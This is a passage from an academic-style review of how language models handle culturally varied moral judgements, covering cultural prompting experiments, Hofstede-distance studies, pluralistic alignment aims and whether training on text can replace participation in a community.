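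The argument a model writes before its verdict may not have influenced the verdict either. The wording of the question might already make the model likely to condemn an act, and it might then write a plausible argument for doing so. Researchers could test this by changing a step in the argument and letting the model continue. If it gives the same verdict after they replace "he broke a promise" with "he never made a promise", the promise probably did not matter much. Haidt suspected something similar in people who kept condemning an act after they ran out of reasons.

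The written reasons are still worth studying because users read them and may find them convincing. Members of a community can also judge whether the reasons follow from the community's premises, whatever process produced the text.

### Whether translated dilemmas can reveal local concepts

In the six-language experiment, researchers checked their translations with similarity software and found that versions of the same dilemma were similar across languages. This suggests that the translations kept the subject of each dilemma, but the detective story shows how much such software can miss. Even an accurately translated dilemma may seem odd to its readers. If a community expects a niece to care for her widowed aunt, a dilemma that treats helping as the niece's choice leaves out her obligation.

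Translated dilemmas also keep the answers English speakers gave. When a model judges an English case translated into Arabic, researchers count its verdict as wrong if it differs from the English speakers' judgement, even if most Arabic speakers would agree with the model. UniMoral avoids this by using judgements from speakers of each language, as CMoralEval does for Chinese. But the UniMoral researchers still classified every explanation with the same ten theories, nearly all of them from Western philosophy. An argument from *dharma*, the Hindu idea of duties that belong to a person's position, would probably go under duty-based ethics, next to Immanuel Kant's rules for all rational beings. This might be why Hindi stood out, although the published results cannot confirm it.

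A dilemma from another culture can reveal local concepts if people can answer it in their own words. Tibetan monks discussed Heinz's theft in terms of suffering over many lifetimes, which Kohlberg had not asked about, and the Korean reader found a familiar proverb in a Dutch detective story. Researchers are much less likely to discover such ideas when respondents can only choose between two verdicts, or when a model sorts their reasons into categories chosen in advance.

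## Telling a language model which culture to answer for

People who ask a language model for advice can reveal where they come from by writing in their own language, naming their country, or both. Lu, Song and Zhang found that telling GPT-4 in English that it was Chinese had much the same effect as asking in Chinese, but they tested only one country. Later studies have separated the two signals more carefully.

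### Advice under four conditions

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, an eldest child has a chance of a career abroad, but their parents at home need support. In another, a newly married woman does not want to leave her job, though her husband and both families expect her to. Each dilemma ends with "What should I do?"

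Each model first answered the dilemmas once in plain English, as a baseline. It then answered them under three other conditions for each of nine countries: Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany and Japan. Prompts that stated a country used a sentence such as "I am from India." Together, these conditions produced 840 answers.

Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored every answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). An answer telling the wife that her career was her own decision would score near 5, while one telling her to put the family's peace first would score near 1. The two judges' scores correlated only moderately (0.575), and the audit averaged them.

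| Language | Country stated | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| English | No | 4.23 |
| Native language | No | 3.94 |
| Native language | Yes | 3.74 |
| English | Yes | 3.71 |

Naming a country made the advice less individualist on average, but the average score stayed well above the midpoint of 3. Only the Hindi answers to users who named India fell below the midpoint, at 2.93. Naming Germany in English raised the score to 4.40, so the models were responding to the particular country, not just to the mention of a country.

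The next table shows the effects for each model. The first two columns give Cohen's *d*, and the third gives points on the five-point scale. Negative numbers mean a shift towards collectivist advice.

| Model | Stating a country in English | Switching to the native language | Native language instead of English, with the country stated in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.55 | −0.39 | −0.14 |
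| GPT-5.4 | −0.61 | −0.32 | +0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.21 | −0.75 | +0.14 |

The first column is meant to isolate the effect of stating the country, because both prompts are in English. However, the judges' instructions also named the user's country, so the judges might have scored the same advice differently for an Indian and an American. The Nigerian answers allow a rough check, because the "native language" there was English. Without a stated country, the Nigerian prompts were identical to the baseline and only the judges' instructions differed. The scores were 4.17 and 4.23, so knowing the country seems to have affected the judges little in this case. Adding "I am from Nigeria" then lowered the score to about 3.8. The effect of stating a country therefore looks real, although each model gave only ten baseline answers, and for Claude the 95 per cent interval runs from −1.35 to 0.13,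 which includes zero.

The second column compares the native language with English when neither prompt states a country. The difference combines the effect of the language with the same possible bias in the judges and any changes Google Translate made to the dilemmas.

The third column is the cleanest test of language because the user's country is the same in both conditions. The native language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, while GPT-5.4 showed no reliable difference. But both shifts are small, and a researcher testing three models would normally require a p-value below about 0.017. Claude's is 0.017 and Gemini's is 0.034. The audit therefore gives better evidence that stating a country affects the advice than that language shifts the two models' advice in opposite directions.

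Jeripity Venkata also compared the advice with local values and concluded that it was 0.76 points too individualist on average. This result is much less secure, because four of the five survey questions do not measure what the audit uses them to measure. The audit uses question 45 for attitudes to divorce, but in the World Values Survey (2024) that question is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. It uses question 75 for gender roles, but in the German data from the World Values Survey (2023) that question is about confidence in universities. In the American data, the question it uses for obedience is about whether men make better business executives, and the one it uses for deference to authority is about confidence in the government.

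The numbers are also doubtful. By the audit's own formula, the American answers about the government in the World Values Survey come to about 3.6, not the 4.10 it lists. The claim that the models treat Japanese users as more collectivist than they are also depends on comparing the models' answers with the survey's. The differences between the four conditions don't depend on the survey, because they come from comparing the models' answers only with one another.

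### Approaching a country's survey profile

The audit told the models who the user was. Cultural prompting usually tells the model whom to imitate, as Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, did with instructions such as "You are an average person from France answering a survey question." They gave eight models a 24-question survey designed by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, and his colleague Michael Minkov. It produces scores on six dimensions, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The researchers measured how far a model was from a country by adding up the gaps between their scores:

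distance = sum over the six dimensions of |model's score − country's score|

The researchers called a total distance of up to 90 strong alignment and up to 120 soft alignment. When no country was named, five of the eight models came closest to the United States. This table shows the average distance across the eight models, calculated from the published totals.

| Country | No country named | Told to answer as that country |
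|---|---|---|
| United States | 128 | 112 |
| India | 159 | 124 |
| Iran | 141 | 146 |
| Japan | 209 | 169 |
| China | 210 | 173 |
| France | 164 | 186 |

The instruction helped for four countries, but the models were still far from the Japanese and Chinese profiles. It failed for France. Every model told to be French was closer to the American profile than to the French one, by 72 points on average.

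GPT-5 seems to have failed in another way, using one profile for the West and another for everywhere else on individualism, unequal power and indulgence. Its individualism scores were 88 for the United States and 92 for France, but between −4 and 13 for Japan, Iran, India and China. It also gave the four Asian countries similar scores for unequal power and for indulgence. When told to be Iranian, it gave scores that were 203 points from Iran's but only 84 from China's. When told to be Chinese, it gave scores that were 181 points from China's.

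In a second study, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), Luther and Brown combined the instruction with a change of language. Without the instruction, the six models were on average 225 points from China in English and 191 in Chinese. Telling them to be Chinese reduced the distance to 158 in English and 177 in Chinese, so naming China in English worked best on average. GPT-4.1 was only 89 points from China when asked in Chinese with no country named. The two DeepSeek models, made by a Chinese company, were closer to the United States than to China under every combination of language and instruction.

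The distances should be interpreted with some caution because Luther and Brown added a constant to each dimension to centre the range of the models' scores on 50. A different constant could bring a model closer to one country and further from another. It would not change how similar GPT-5's four Asian profiles are to each other, since the same constant applies to all of them.

### When adaptation becomes stereotyping

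Suppose the newly married woman tells a model that she is from India, and the model then gives more weight to what her husband's family expects. Knowing her country may help the model understand her circumstances, such as how her relatives might react if she refuses. But it is weak evidence of her own values, and she has already said that she wants to keep her job. If the model tells her to give way because most people in her country supposedly would, it replaces her view with an average. Many of the Druze women whom Wainryb and Turiel interviewed would have received bad advice from such a model.

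The audit's main score can't separate useful adaptation from stereotyping, because a warning about the family's reaction and an instruction to obey could both lower it. One judge also scored how far the advice supported personal autonomy, and each model averaged between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5, so the models probably rarely told people simply to obey. Researchers could test for stereotyping by stating a country and a personal view that is unusual there, then checking which one the advice follows.

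Guessing a user's background from her language is riskier than using what she says about herself. *StereoTales* (2026) examined the characters that 23 models invented for stories in different languages. When the prompt was in Portuguese, about 80 per cent of the characters with an identifiable origin came from Latin America and very few came from Europe. A user in Lisbon would therefore mostly get stories about Latin Americans.

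Yet a model that makes no guess about the user is still not neutral. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) found that when prompts left the country open, 60 per cent of Gemma-2-9B's answers fitted the United States or Britain best. A simple classifier could often tell from the model's internal numbers which of 22 countries a statement concerned, so the model had information about other cultures but did not use it by default.

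### Three aims for a pluralistic model

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things developers might want from a model that serves people with different values. Suppose a woman discovers that her brother is selling diluted medicine and asks whether she should report him to the police.

The first aim is Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window", the range of views that the public finds acceptable. The model should present every reasonable answer to a question *x*, a set written *W*(*x*). A response might include that many people would report the brother at once because patients could die, that others would confront him first, and that some would refuse to hand over a brother but would warn his customers.

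Somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues include any answer that significant parts of the population would accept, so the decision depends on which population is meant. "A widow must not eat fish" would count as reasonable around the temple in Bhubaneswar but not in Hyde Park. A badly drawn window of reasonable answers can also make a fringe opinion look as well supported as a common one.

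The second aim is steerable pluralism, in which the model answers faithfully from a view that someone specifies. If the woman asked for the view of a person who puts family loyalty first, the model might tell her to make her brother stop and repay his customers without involving the police. Cultural prompting is an attempt at this kind of steering. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation as steering, but cultural prompting and personalisation can conflict, since steering a model towards Indian views in general may steer it away from the views of a particular Indian user.

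*Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of decisions in organisations, adds evidence that a model's verdicts alone do not show whether it followed the view it was given. In one field, models were about equally accurate in their final decisions but differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's.

The third aim is distributional pluralism, in which the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Suppose 60 per cent of a country's people would report the brother, 30 per cent would confront him first and 10 per cent would say nothing. A researcher who asked the model a hundred times should get answers in roughly those proportions. This is useful for trying out a survey but poor for advising people, because one in ten people who asked would be told to keep quiet.

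Training a model to follow requests may make the third aim harder to reach. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of models' answers and people's answers before and after such training, with zero meaning that the two are identical. For survey answers from Japan, Gemma 7B's distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the distance also rose in almost all the other comparisons. A plausible reason is that only the first stage of training rewards a model for reproducing how often people write something.

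More elaborate methods don't always help with the first aim. On health questions, *VITAL* (2025) found that ordinary prompting covered more of the relevant values than combining answers from several community-specific models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present several views by itself.

### Training on what communities write and choose

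Developers can also change what a model learns from. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) describes two such sources. CultureBank is a collection of customs that TikTok and Reddit users described, and PRISM is a set of conversations between language models and 1,500 people whose backgrounds were recorded. *LKValues* (2026) turned Sri Lankan news into training examples in English and Sinhala, covering 40 local values. The 73,068 entries concern real situations in the country, but they came from English-language outlets, which may report less about people who read only Sinhala or Tamil.

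*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India which answers to everyday requests they preferred. This is more direct than learning from Reddit posts or news articles, whose writers did not set out to teach a model. Preferences varied widely within every country, but nearly all the English answers from 21 models favoured secular values and self-expression. The answers matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

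This uniformity makes people's rankings of a model's answers less useful for training. Someone who tells a model she is struggling with a loss may want comfort that refers to her faith, but if every answer is secular, her choice cannot show this. Only 15 per cent of ordinary sets of four answers contained even one that reflected traditional values.

Zhang and colleagues raised this share to 60 per cent by asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values". The four standard methods they tried for adapting a model all worked better with these sets of answers. Answers from one model prompted this way were more useful than ordinary answers from 21 models. The team then collected 233,319 comparisons from people in the five countries.

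The result shows that models can learn preferences that don't show up in ordinary data. But people mostly chose among answers that a model had written, so they could pick a religious condolence, but it might not be the one their own community would use. The tests also covered only a few broad values, and an automated judge decided whether the models had moved towards them. People explained 44 per cent of their choices, and those explanations may be a better source of local reasons.

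More local data is not always better. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) reports experiments with Arabic, Japanese and Chinese training data in which the same selection of texts could improve one family of models and make another worse.

### Whether text can replace taking part

Sociocultural theory gives reasons both to expect such training to succeed and to doubt that it will. Vygotsky held that words are signs people take over from others and use to think. If he was right, text is a cultural tool, and a model that learns to predict a community's writing may learn much of the practice behind it.

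*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this side. In the study, 555 Americans rated from 0 to 9 how appropriate various acts are in various places, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's were. Three later models did better than 96 to 99 per cent of participants.

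The comparison favours the models, because they estimated the average opinion while people gave their own. Americans are also among the populations covered most in the models' training data. Still, the models clearly learned many unwritten rules without experiencing the situations where those rules apply.

GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7, while Americans gave it 6.4. Churchgoers know that worshippers read from hymn books and Bibles, but this may be too obvious for anyone to write about. All the models tended to make similar errors, possibly because the same things are missing from their training text.

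The other side holds that moral understanding requires participation. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) argues that culture is something people do, and that a system trained on what people say about a culture can learn only stereotypes. The argument can be extended to morality. The boy in Bhubaneswar who offers his widowed aunt fish has his grandmother to correct him, and he must go on living with both women. If he later gives his aunt bad advice, she can demand an explanation from him, but a model could give her the same advice and never have to face her.

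Defenders of text can answer that people correct models too, by ranking the models' answers during training. But those raters may not belong to the aunt's community, and they usually judge an answer without seeing what happens to anyone who follows it.

The view that a model can learn a culture from text would gain support if a model trained on a community's ordinary writing could predict members' judgements in new cases, including how they differ between men and women or young and old, and if members accepted its reasons about as often as they accept one another's. If the model kept making errors about matters that people deal with daily but rarely write about, however much text it read, that would support the view that learning a culture takes participation. An experiment could give one copy of a model corrections from community members and another copy the same number from outsiders, then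 test both on cases neither group had discussed.

If the members' corrections helped more, defenders of text could still say that the corrections were just the missing text. Researchers could also study people, comparing those who have read a community's literature for years but never lived there with migrants who live there but read little. If the readers judged new cases as well as the migrants did, participation would look less necessary, at least for adults who had already learned one morality by taking part in it.

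If moral understanding includes answering to other people by definition, no test of accuracy can settle the claim about accountability. Researchers could test the weaker claim that having to answer to others improves someone's judgement. Members of a community could review a model's advice over several months and report what happened when people followed it, while a copy of the model received only rankings. If the first model then improved more on unrelated cases, this would support the view that correction needs to include the consequences.
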